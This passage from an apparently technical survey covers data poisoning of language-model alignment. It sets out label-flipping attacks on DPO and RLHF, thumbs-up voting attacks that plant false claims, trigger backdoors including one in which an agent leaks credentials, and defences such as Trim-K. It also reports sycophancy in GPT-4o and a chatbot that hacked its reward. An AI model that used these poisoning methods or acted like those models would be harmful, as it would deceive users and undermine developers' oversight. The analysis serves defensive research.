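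The effect of flipping a label doesn't depend on the probability p. If p is 73%, as in the earlier Bradley-Terry example, the two labels push in opposite directions with strengths of 0.27 and 0.73, so the flip makes a total difference of 1. If p is 50%, both strengths are 0.5, and the total is again 1. Each flip therefore shifts the gradient by a fixed amount in a fixed direction throughout training, so an attacker can calculate these shifts in advance.

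The result also suggests why ranking pairs by their reward gap worked so well. In a log-linear model, the gap measures how far a pair's shift lies along the direction the weights moved in clean training. Flipping the pairs with the largest gaps therefore pushes the weights most directly in the opposite direction.

### The smallest possible number of flips

Suppose the attacker wants training to end at a particular set of weights. Training ends where the gradients of all the pairs, plus a small term that keeps the weights near their starting point, add up to zero. At the attacker's target weights, the sum with honest labels is not zero. This sum is called the target gradient, g†, and the attacker needs to find flips that together change it by exactly −g†. This is like picking coins from a pile to reach an exact total, except that each coin's value is a list of hundreds of numbers.

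A minimum follows from the size of the coins. Yang and colleagues assume that no feature list has a length greater than 1, so the difference between two of them has a length of at most 2, and one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. Therefore

number of flips ≥ ‖g†‖ / (2β)

where ‖g†‖ is the length of the target gradient. If that length is 20 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 20 / 0.2 = 100 flips. If the attacker will accept weights where a gradient of length 2 remains, the minimum falls to 18 / 0.2 = 90.

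Reaching the minimum would take 100 pairs whose answers are as different as possible and whose shifts all point the same way. If the shifts were all at right angles, 100 flips would produce a combined shift of length 2 instead of 20. A dataset full of similar comparisons is therefore easier to attack than a varied one.

Under this formula, a developer would gain little protection from lowering β. Each flip becomes weaker, but most of the target gradient also shrinks in proportion to β. In the experiments by Pathmanathan and colleagues, a lower β made the models more vulnerable.

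Finding the best set of flips is a hard computational problem in general. Yang and colleagues propose two methods. One treats the problem as a search for the nearest point in a many-dimensional grid, which can find the smallest set but becomes slow as the dataset grows. The other picks the pair whose shift best matches the target, subtracts that shift, and repeats with the remainder until little is left. It is much faster, but it makes more mistakes when many pairs resemble one another.

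The tests of both methods were small and did not involve generating text from any of the models. The researchers took real comparisons from Reddit and used a frozen encoder to turn the text into features. They picked seven flips among 50 pairs, or ten among 401, calculated the model those flips would produce, and checked whether the algorithms could recover the flips. This guaranteed that an exact solution existed, which a real attacker could not count on. In a direct comparison on 50 pairs, both methods found all seven flips. The resulting model was about 19 times further from the clean model than models in the related tests were from their targets.

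Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, tested a similar idea on complete language models. When a dataset has many more pairs than the model has features, many different sets of flips lead to almost the same result, so the attacker can look for the smallest. The researchers started with RankPoison's flips, calculated a smaller set and trained three models with DPO.

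The method reduced the number of flips by 8% to 13% on a dataset of 74,000 pairs. On one of 161,000 pairs, it reduced them by 20% to 30%, which lowered the poisoning rate from 5% to between 3.5% and 4%. The models still wrote longer answers than normal, but using fewer flips sometimes weakened the attack. In Phi-3.5 mini, the increase in length on the larger dataset fell by half. The method did not reduce the number of flips on a dataset with fewer training pairs than the models had features.

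### Flipping labels or adding pairs

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied an attacker who adds new pairs instead of flipping labels. They examined how many pairs it takes to bring a model to a chosen target when honest data already exists. The number depends on the size of the existing dataset. Yang and colleagues summarise the relationship as directly proportional, so with twice as much honest data, the attacker must add about twice as many pairs.

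The same algebra shows why flipping a label has more effect than adding a pair. A flip removes an honest label and adds a false one. An added pair only adds a false label, and its push weakens as the model gives that label a higher probability. If the target model would give the false label a probability of 73%, an added copy of that pair pushes with a strength of 0.27 at the target, so it takes nearly four copies to match one flip.

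The two attacks scale more similarly than they first appear to. The bound on flips has no explicit term for the size of the dataset, but it depends on the target gradient, which is a sum over all the pairs. If a developer doubles the dataset with similar comparisons, the target gradient roughly doubles, and so does the minimum number of flips. For both attacks, adding honest data raises the number of pairs an attacker needs to poison but does little to raise the percentage of the dataset they make up.

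Nika and colleagues also found that the further the target is from the starting model, the more DPO tends to keep the model near its start compared with RLHF that uses a reward model. But Pathmanathan and colleagues found DPO easier to poison than the PPO models in Zurich, and suspected that two stages of training made those models more robust. The first result concerns how hard it is to reach an exact target and the second concerns the effect of a trigger, so they don't directly conflict, but it remains unclear which training method is safer in general.

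### Where the theory stops

Both calculations depend on log-linear models, whose features stay fixed during training. Training a language model usually changes the features too, so the shift from a flip depends on the current weights. Yang and colleagues show that their formula still holds at any given setting of the weights. But if a set of flips adds up correctly at the target weights, that only means training could stop there, and it may end somewhere else. Kusaka and colleagues were able to use fewer flips, which suggests that the approximation has some practical value, though their full models also behaved less predictably than the theory.

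Both calculations also assume that the attacker wants one exact set of weights. For someone who wants a chatbot to praise a company, a huge number of different weights would do, and some may take far fewer flipped labels to reach than the target in the calculation. A developer therefore can't treat the minimum number of flips for any one target as a safety margin.

The most demanding assumption is about the attacker's access. To choose the best flips, the attacker must know the features and honest label of every pair and be able to change any label. Nika and colleagues instead assume that the attacker knows the full training set-up and can write a pair of answers with any desired difference in features. An ordinary rater has none of this knowledge or access. If a project assigns pairs at random, a rater who labels 1% of them will receive only about two of the 212 that Pathmanathan and colleagues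 selected.

Choosing which labels to flip is more useful to an employee or intruder who can edit the finished file. They could easily flip thousands of labels, but flipping fewer would leave fewer altered records for an auditor to find.

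## Ordinary users who vote on answers: the MIT feedback experiment

An ordinary chatbot user has less access to a training run than any attacker described so far, and can only write prompts and rate answers thumbs up or thumbs down. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this access is enough to teach a model something false.

### How a vote in one conversation changes answers in another

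The attacker first has to get the model to write the false statement. In the simplest version, the prompt tells the model to flip a coin and reply on heads that a wag is an animal from the African jungle that likes eating apples, or on tails that a wag is not a recognized species, which is true. The attacker then gives the false reply a thumbs up and the true one a thumbs down.

A vote records that a user liked an answer, but not why. Training then makes the sentence about the jungle more likely after similar prompts, and the attacker's prompt contains both the coin game and the word "wag". The same weights produce all the model's answers, so some of the change can carry over to a user who asks about wags without mentioning a coin. In a second version, the attacker ends the prompt with the question "What is a Wag?", which brings it closer to what an ordinary user would type.

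The coin flip keeps the model undecided. If the model never gives the false reply, the attacker has nothing to reward, and if it always gives it, a reward changes nothing. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the model gives the false one with probability p. A thumbs up then raises that answer's score with a strength of 1 − p, as in the Bradley-Terry formula, but the attacker gets to cast that vote only a fraction p of the time. Therefore

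average push per attempt = p × (1 − p)

This is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only about 0.05 when p is 5% or 95%. Real models came fairly close to an even split. GPT-5 gave the false reply 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5 7B 47% and Zephyr 7B 68%.

### What the votes changed

Hillel and colleagues mainly trained Zephyr 7B, a small open model, and checked their results on the Qwen model. The standard training set had 2,000 examples, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public preference dataset. They used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which resembles DPO but learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. A script assembled the conversations and assigned the votes, so no real users took part.

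The table shows how often the trained model gave the attacker's answer. The first row is a comparison in which the researchers wrote the training examples themselves, without the coin game.

| False or harmful content | What the attacker controls | Choosing between two answers | Writing an open-ended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about an invented animal | The training examples | 97% | 93% |
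| Claims about an invented animal | Prompts and votes | 65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | Prompts and votes | 81% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | Prompts and votes | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false claim about the animal 5% of the time. The coin game alone raised this to 51%, and adding the question raised it to 65%. The financial stories included a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500 share index. The model chose such stories 34% of the time before the attack, because small models often guess wrongly about financial news. The insecure code fetched data from a cryptocurrency exchange without checking that the site was genuine, which would let a criminal intercept the connection.

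The model's scores on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed.

### Where the attack barely worked

The results for invented facts and false news look much weaker when the model has to answer in its own words. With training sets of up to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model still gave its original answers to open-ended questions. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Even with 5,000 votes, half of all the feedback, an attacker would thus plant a claim that most users who asked about it would not see.

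The first row of the table helps explain this. When the researchers wrote the examples directly, the model repeated the claim in 93% of open-ended answers, so preference training can teach a model a new fact. The difficulty is getting the claim to carry over from the coin game to an ordinary question. A multiple-choice test makes this easier because the false statement is already in the question, and the model only has to prefer it.

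The code attack worked better in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it contradict what it knows. If so, ordinary users threaten a model's habits more than its factual accuracy.

The effects were also small under DPO. With 200 poisoned pairs out of 2,000, the model's choices of the false claim about the animal rose by about 11% in the multiple-choice test, and the claim appeared in 5% of open-ended answers. The researchers call these results comparable to KTO's, but they are far below the 65% that KTO produced with the same prompts.

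A developer could also block the simplest version of the attack by filtering out votes on answers that the user dictated, since the false sentence appears word for word in the attacker's prompt. The code attack would be harder to filter because its prompt specifies only one setting and the model writes the rest.

### Does a larger dataset dilute the attacker?

One user could never supply 10% of the votes on a popular chatbot. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The attack is therefore realistic only if its success depends on the number of poisoned votes rather than their share of the total.

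Hillel and colleagues varied the two separately in the financial news test and found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false story 73% of the time. They suggest this is because the poisoned votes all push in the same direction, while most honest votes concern other subjects and don't cancel them. The test was multiple-choice, though, and the researchers did not show that 100 votes could change open-ended answers.

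The strongest evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters comes from pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave the larger models proportionally more text, as developers usually do, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish, to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

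The backdoor worked with 250 poisoned documents in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The attack failed with 100 documents.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to training on votes. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German after a trigger. They needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

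For the Llama experiment, they fitted the formula

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

where n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the results about as well, but any good fit would show the same weak dependence on n.

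The required number varies by attack. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers lowered the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step. More complicated behaviour also seems to need more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the largest model ran the malicious command on only about 10% of prompts, even after training on roughly 500,000 poisoned documents with a rare trigger.

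In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested whether planting a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data. The backdoor makes an AI agent leak a user's credentials while it does its normal work. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Backdoors became common at about 1,000. Clean examples did not prevent the backdoor but helped hide it. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models almost never misbehaved without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority.

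Adding clean data can even make an otherwise ineffective attack work. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. When they trained a copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

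Their explanation is that the poisoned lists alone leave two possible causes for the odd behaviour, the number task and the name. The clean lists rule out the task, so the model connects the behaviour with the name. They express this in a simple statistical model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))

Here P is the number of poisoned examples, C is the number of clean ones, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, and with q at 1, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 3% on their own and 76% with 100,000 clean ones. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and adding more of it has no effect. In the experiment, replacing all the clean lists with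 general instructions did reduce the German answers to zero.

### Why the theory predicts proportional growth

These results seem to contradict the theoretical work by Nika and colleagues, in which an attacker needs more poisoned pairs as the honest dataset grows, but the difference comes mostly from the attacker's goal. The theory assumes an attacker who wants to control the model's answers to every prompt, so all the honest data can counteract the attack. An attacker who wants to plant one claim or one trigger has to overcome only the honest data relevant to it.

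Suppose 100 malicious votes favour the answer that wags exist, and 900 honest votes favour the answer that they don't. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry probability for the false answer is 100 / (100 + 900), or 10%. If the honest votes double to 1,800, the probability falls to about 5%, and the attacker must also double their votes, to 200, to bring it back to 10%. But if the 900 extra votes are about cooking, the count for wags is still 100 to 900. And if no honest user has voted on wags, no votes oppose the attacker's, however large the dataset is.

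In a real model, votes on different subjects affect the same weights, so the separation is never complete. Still, the example explains why backdoors are hard to dilute. Attackers choose triggers that honest data doesn't contain. In the Llama experiment, Souly and colleagues added ordinary instructions but no examples in which the trigger appeared and the model still refused.

The poisoned share of the training data should matter more when an attacker wants to change the model's behaviour in general. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the pretraining text without planting a backdoor and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage followed a power law, C × ε^a, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Doubling the clean data while keeping the poison fixed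 would halve ε and so reduce the damage.

The rule that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data may not apply to RLHF with a separate reward model. Souly and colleagues tested pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and Hillel and colleagues tested KTO and DPO. The Zurich experiment did use a reward model, and there the share of poisoned prompts seemed to matter more than their number.

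Later training can also remove what an attacker has planted. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5 Turbo models that switched to German after the trigger and trained them to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples brought the attack's success rate below 30%. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used planted online comments to make models favour one name over another. After instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Regular retraining on fresh votes may therefore remove the effects of an old attack, but each round of training also gives the attacker another chance.

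### When honest votes spoiled a model

User votes have already helped make a major chatbot worse, without any attacker. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. During reinforcement learning, the company combines several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not isolate the effect of the votes. It suspected that changes to the model's memory of past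 conversations and the use of fresher data also contributed.

The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. Two days later, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

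A few hundred hostile votes probably could not have done this. Flattery is possible in almost any conversation, so an attacker who wanted more of it would have to compete with votes on every subject. Honest users had this effect because many of them slightly preferred agreeable answers, and a preference shared by millions does not average out. OpenAI concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

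*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a similar problem in a live test. The researchers trained a chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions, which users can leave on its messages. A moderate version earned 9.7% more of these reactions than the original and an aggressive version earned 28% more, with the largest gains in role-play, companionship and relationship advice. The aggressive version also visibly hacked its reward, finding ways to earn reactions without giving better answers.

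### Who trains on votes, and how they filter them

OpenAI confirmed in 2025 that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in training. Anthropic says it may train its models on the feedback users give through similar buttons. When someone votes on one of Claude's answers, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years. A single vote can therefore add a long text of the user's choosing to the possible training data.

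Neither company has explained how it would detect hostile votes. In its two accounts of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promises better tests of the finished model but does not mention screening the votes. Anthropic describes tools that filter or obscure sensitive data, but they are meant to protect users' privacy. Either company may have defences that it keeps secret so that attackers can't study them. Hillel and colleagues say they contacted the major developers about the attack.

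Screening votes by quality would be difficult because honest feedback is uneven. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined how people responded to chatbots in two large collections of real conversations. Positive feedback was rare, and the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average. If thumbs-up votes are as rare, a few hundred malicious ones would make up a larger share of positive feedback than of all conversations. Some honest users also seem to reward a model for going along with unpleasant requests, so their votes could look like an attack.

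It might work better to look for accounts that vote unusually often or keep returning to one odd subject, but this requires knowing which votes came from the same account. Anthropic separates feedback from user and customer IDs before using it, which protects privacy. Unless it checks for these patterns first, though, 100 votes from one account would look like votes from 100 people.

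## Training methods that tolerate false labels: Trim-K and its rivals

A developer who suspects that some labels are false, but can't tell which, can change the training method so that false labels do less damage. Researchers have proposed many such methods, mostly to handle honest mistakes. These methods often assume that errors are random, which isn't true when an attacker chooses which labels to flip.

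### Correcting for a known rate of mistakes

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed a correction to DPO in 2024 that shows the difference clearly. It assumes that raters pick the wrong answer by accident with a known probability ε. The loss for each pair becomes

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the label as given − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

If the answer an honest rater would choose has a reward 1 higher than the other answer's, the ordinary loss is 0.31 with the honest label and 1.31 with a false one. With ε = 0.3, the corrected losses are −0.44 and 2.06. Over many such pairs, 70% of them labeled honestly, the corrected loss averages 0.7 × (−0.44) + 0.3 × 2.06 = 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss would be if every label were honest.

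The correction achieves this by exaggerating every label. Flipping a label changes its pair's push on the model by 1 under ordinary DPO, but by 1 / (1 − 2ε) under the corrected loss, which is 2.5 when ε = 0.3. The exaggerated honest labels make up for the exaggerated false ones when mistakes are random, but the correction magnifies an attack if the attacker chooses flips that all push the same way.

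Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) measured both effects in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They compared each trained model with one trained on clean labels, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Zero means the models are identical. With 30% of the labels flipped at random, the correction reduced the divergence from 0.041 to 0.010. With 30% flipped by a targeted attack, it increased the divergence from 0.289 to 1.079.

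Other methods treat labels that a model struggles to fit as probable mistakes. This makes sense for honest errors, since *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports that noisy pairs are hard for reward models to fit and cause sharp fluctuations in training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) assumes that false labels are sparse outliers, meaning that only a few labels are wrong but those few can be very wrong. This is a weaker assumption than a fixed error rate.

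If enough of an attacker's labels push the model in the same direction, the model learns them, and the honest labels that contradict them become the outliers with a high loss. A method that gives less weight to high-loss pairs can then end up discounting the honest labels. In tests by Yang and colleagues, one such method did almost as badly against the targeted attack as the corrected loss did; its divergence was 1.066.

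### How Trim-K works

Yang and colleagues propose a defence, Trim-K, that relies on the fixed gradient shift each flipped label causes in a log-linear model. Trim-K removes the pairs that would do the most damage if their labels were false, without trying to find the false labels.

1. The developer chooses K, the largest number of labels that an attacker could have flipped.
2. Each pair gets a score, β × ‖ψ(A) − ψ(B)‖, where ψ(A) and ψ(B) are the features of the two answers. This is how far a flip would move the gradient.
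3. The developer removes the K pairs with the highest scores.
4. Ordinary DPO runs on the remaining pairs.

The score doesn't depend on which answer is labeled "chosen", so an attacker can't hide a flipped label by changing the score. The developer calculates the scores once, before training, and needs no trusted labels.

Soft-Trim-K keeps all the pairs but gives the top K less weight:

weight = e^(−(K + 1 − rank) / τ)

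The highest-scoring pair has rank 1. The developer sets the constant τ. With K at 100 and τ at 50, the top pair has a weight of 0.14 and the hundredth 0.98. A very small τ gives the same result as Trim-K, and a very large one gives ordinary DPO.

### The price of discarding good data

Yang and colleagues compare the gradient under Trim-K with the gradient that ordinary DPO would produce from a completely clean dataset. The difference has two parts. One is the bias from discarding good data, which occurs even without an attack. The other is the surviving attack effect, which comes from flipped pairs whose scores were too low for Trim-K to remove them. If N is the number of pairs and s is the highest score left after trimming, then

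discarding bias ≤ (K × s + sum of the K removed scores) / N

surviving attack effect ≤ K × s / (N − K)

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs and K is 100. The top 100 pairs each score 0.2, and the rest score 0.02. Without a defence, the worst attack flips the top 100 and shifts the average gradient by 100 × 0.2 / 10,000 = 0.002. After trimming, the attacker can flip only low-scoring pairs, which shifts the average by at most 100 × 0.02 / 9,900, or about 0.0002. But discarding pairs also introduces a bias, which is bounded by (2 + 20) / 10,000 = 0.0022. The total guaranteed bound is therefore about 0.0024, worse than the 0.002 without a defence.

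For any dataset, the bound on the discarding bias includes the sum of the K removed scores divided by N, which is the worst case without a defence. The guarantee therefore can't show that trimming is better than doing nothing.

The actual bias should usually be smaller. The bound covers the worst case, in which the model gives the honest labels a probability near zero and every honest pair contributes its full score to the gradient. If the model gives each honest label a probability of 73%, an honest pair contributes only 0.27 of its score, while a flip still shifts the gradient by the whole score. The bias from discarding is then at most 0.27 × 0.0022, or about 0.0006, and the total error is at most 0.0008.

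Yang and colleagues also convert the error in the gradient into a limit on how far the finished model can move. They divide the error by a measure of how sharply the loss curves, and assume that the weights stay within a fixed distance of their starting point. The curvature can be tiny, which would make the limit too large to be useful, so they also tested versions with a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. The penalty increases the curvature but adds a bias.

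### Where trimming wins and where it loses

The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from Reddit and a log-linear model with 384 features. The researchers flipped 48,000 labels, or 30%, which they describe as a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. The table gives the KL divergence from the clean model, averaged over lists of 100 candidate answers. K is zero in the column without an attack.

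| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-scoring pairs flipped | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Penalty only | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
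| Loss corrected for known error rate | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. The divergence was 0.018, and it came entirely from discarding good data, since trimming a clean dataset by the same amount also gave 0.018. Soft-Trim-K's divergence in that clean test was only 0.007.

Against the targeted attack, plain trimming was worse than no defence. Trim-K removed 48,000 pairs, but these included only 42% of the flipped pairs, and the other pairs it removed were honest. The share of false labels in the remaining data therefore fell only from 30% to about 25%. The flipped pairs that Trim-K removed scored, on average, only about twice as high as those it missed, so plenty of pairs useful to the attacker remained.

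Most of the protection against this attack came from the penalty, which reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130. Trimming lowered it further to 0.118. WDPO, an existing method for preferences that vary between groups of people or over time, did better, at 0.103. In this set-up, it also works by penalising movement away from the starting weights. But this penalty also makes a model learn less from honest labels, which is why these methods show a divergence even without an attack.

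Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on three datasets with 6,000 training pairs each. This time they compared the probabilities of only two answers per prompt, so the figures aren't comparable with those above.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | No defence | Trim-K | Penalty only | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences (Reddit) | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
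| | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

Plain Trim-K did not beat the undefended model on any dataset at any of the four poisoning rates tested (5%, 10%, 20% and 30%). With the penalty, it clearly helped at 20% and 30%, but at 5% the penalty did more damage than the attack. This is a serious weakness because even 5% is a high rate for a real attacker.

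The developer also has to guess K. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, trimming discards more good data. In another test, the researchers flipped 20% of the labels and chose the K that brought the model closest to a clean one, a comparison that a real developer couldn't make. For plain Trim-K, the best K was zero, meaning no trimming, in eight of nine runs.

### What theory says about the corrupted share

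Theorists have separately studied how much damage is unavoidable when an attacker can change a share ε of the data in any way, including the answers. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* proposes that the developer work out a range of reward models consistent with the data, allowing for some corruption, and then choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable of them.

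The guarantee depends on what the honest data covers. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, studied several agents that learn at once, each from its own set of preferences. If the honest comparisons cover every direction in feature space, the error bound grows almost in proportion to ε. If they cover only the best strategies and small departures from them, it grows with the square root of ε, the same rate as in earlier work on a single agent. Reducing the corrupted share from 4% to 1% would cut the bound to about a quarter with full coverage, but only to half with the weaker coverage.

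More data doesn't solve the problem if the corrupted share stays the same. In the bounds from Nika and colleagues, the term for ordinary statistical error shrinks as the dataset grows, but the term for corruption does not.

These bounds assume that rewards are linear in known features, and they contain constants that a language model developer couldn't easily calculate. The method behind the near-proportional bound is also impractical because it has to evaluate every possible combination of strategies.

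### Limiting a label before it arrives

In online RLHF, the developer can decide how much a label will count before seeing it. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give less weight to comparisons about which the reward model is uncertain, because a false label has the most influence where there is little earlier evidence to contradict it. If u is the uncertainty and χ is a limit that the developer sets, then

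weight = 1 if u ≤ χ, and χ / u otherwise

With χ at 0.1 and u at 0.5, the label gets a weight of 0.2. Weight times uncertainty never exceeds χ, so C false labels can add at most χ × C to the error that the method allows for. The weight is already fixed, so the attacker can't change it by flipping the label.

Ni and Lai measure the result as regret, the total performance lost compared with the best possible choices. Their bound on regret has one term proportional to the square root of the number of rounds and another proportional to the number of flips. If the number of flips is fixed, the average loss per round therefore falls as training continues. Like Trim-K, the method needs an upper limit on the number of flips.

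The bound applies when a developer wants to improve the worst outcomes rather than the average. For the worst 20% of outcomes, the corruption term is five times as large as for the average, because false labels may affect exactly those outcomes.

The researchers tested the method on a tiny artificial problem with nine options, four possible outcomes and rewards described by two numbers. After 6,000 rounds with 20 flips, its regret was about 2,600 to 2,700 under four kinds of attack, compared with about 5,400 to 5,500 for a robust method that weighted every label equally. A method that assumed honest labels sometimes had lower regret than either because it was less cautious, but its reward estimates became unreliable as flips increased.

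### Cleaning the data with interpretable features

Trim-K's scores don't depend on what the answers mean. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead score pairs by what a reward model has learned about safety. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs, then used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many features that people can often interpret. One feature responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content.

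The researchers searched 16,384 features for those that differed most between chosen and rejected answers. GPT-4o rated how relevant these were to safety, and 32 passed. Each pair's score measures how much more the chosen answer activates the safe features than the rejected answer does, and how much less it activates the unsafe ones.

Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the smaller reward model's result on a safety benchmark from 92.3 to 94.2, and the larger one's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing more did not help further.

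The same scores were far more useful for an attack. When Shi and colleagues flipped the 5% of labels with the highest scores, the smaller model's safety result fell from 92.3 to 71.8, while its result on ordinary chat stayed at about 90. Flipping 5% at random left safety almost unchanged. Choosing pairs by reward gap, the method Pathmanathan and colleagues used against DPO, reduced safety to 77.7 but also cut the chat result to 57.5, a drop that a developer would notice.

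Shi and colleagues didn't test whether cleaning could undo their own attack. Cleaning might work, because swapping the two answers in a pair reverses the sign of its score, so a pair with one of the highest scores would move to the bottom of the list. But they found the safety features with a reward model trained on unpoisoned data, which a developer under attack might not have. The 32 features would also be little use against an attack unrelated to safety, such as one that makes a model praise a company.

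### Comparing groups of raters

In COBRA, a method that Haider, Rahman and colleagues published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, the developer divides the feedback into groups, trains a reward model on each and combines the models' scores in a way that limits the influence of those that disagree with the rest. This should work well if the attackers are concentrated in a few groups, for example because they all came from one supplier.

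If the attackers are spread evenly, each group has about the same share of false labels as the whole dataset. In the Zurich experiment, 212 poisoned conversations, or 0.5% of the dataset, were enough to corrupt a reward model. Dividing that dataset into ten random groups would put about 21 poisoned conversations in each, still 0.5%. If the share of poisoned examples matters more than their number, the reward models trained on all ten groups could learn the trigger. Which matters more for reward models remains uncertain.

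*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* proposes a related method that estimates how reliable each rater is and gives more weight to labels on which raters agree. The method is meant for inconsistent raters, not hostile ones who coordinate their answers.

Methods of combining votes are also limited in what they can guarantee. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who misreport their preferences to pull a model towards their own. It shows that a single such rater can cause arbitrarily large harm under existing RLHF methods. It also proves that any method that removes the incentive to lie must, in the worst case, perform k times worse than the best possible model, where k is the number of raters. With thousands of raters, such a guarantee would be almost useless, although typical results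 could be much better.

### An attacker who knows the defence

An attacker who knows that a developer uses Trim-K would flip only pairs just below the cutoff. In the example with 10,000 pairs, about 1,000 of these flips would have the same effect as 100 flips without a defence. The guarantee from Yang and colleagues covers an attacker who knows the method and flips at most K pairs, but their targeted attack was not designed to avoid the trimmed pairs.

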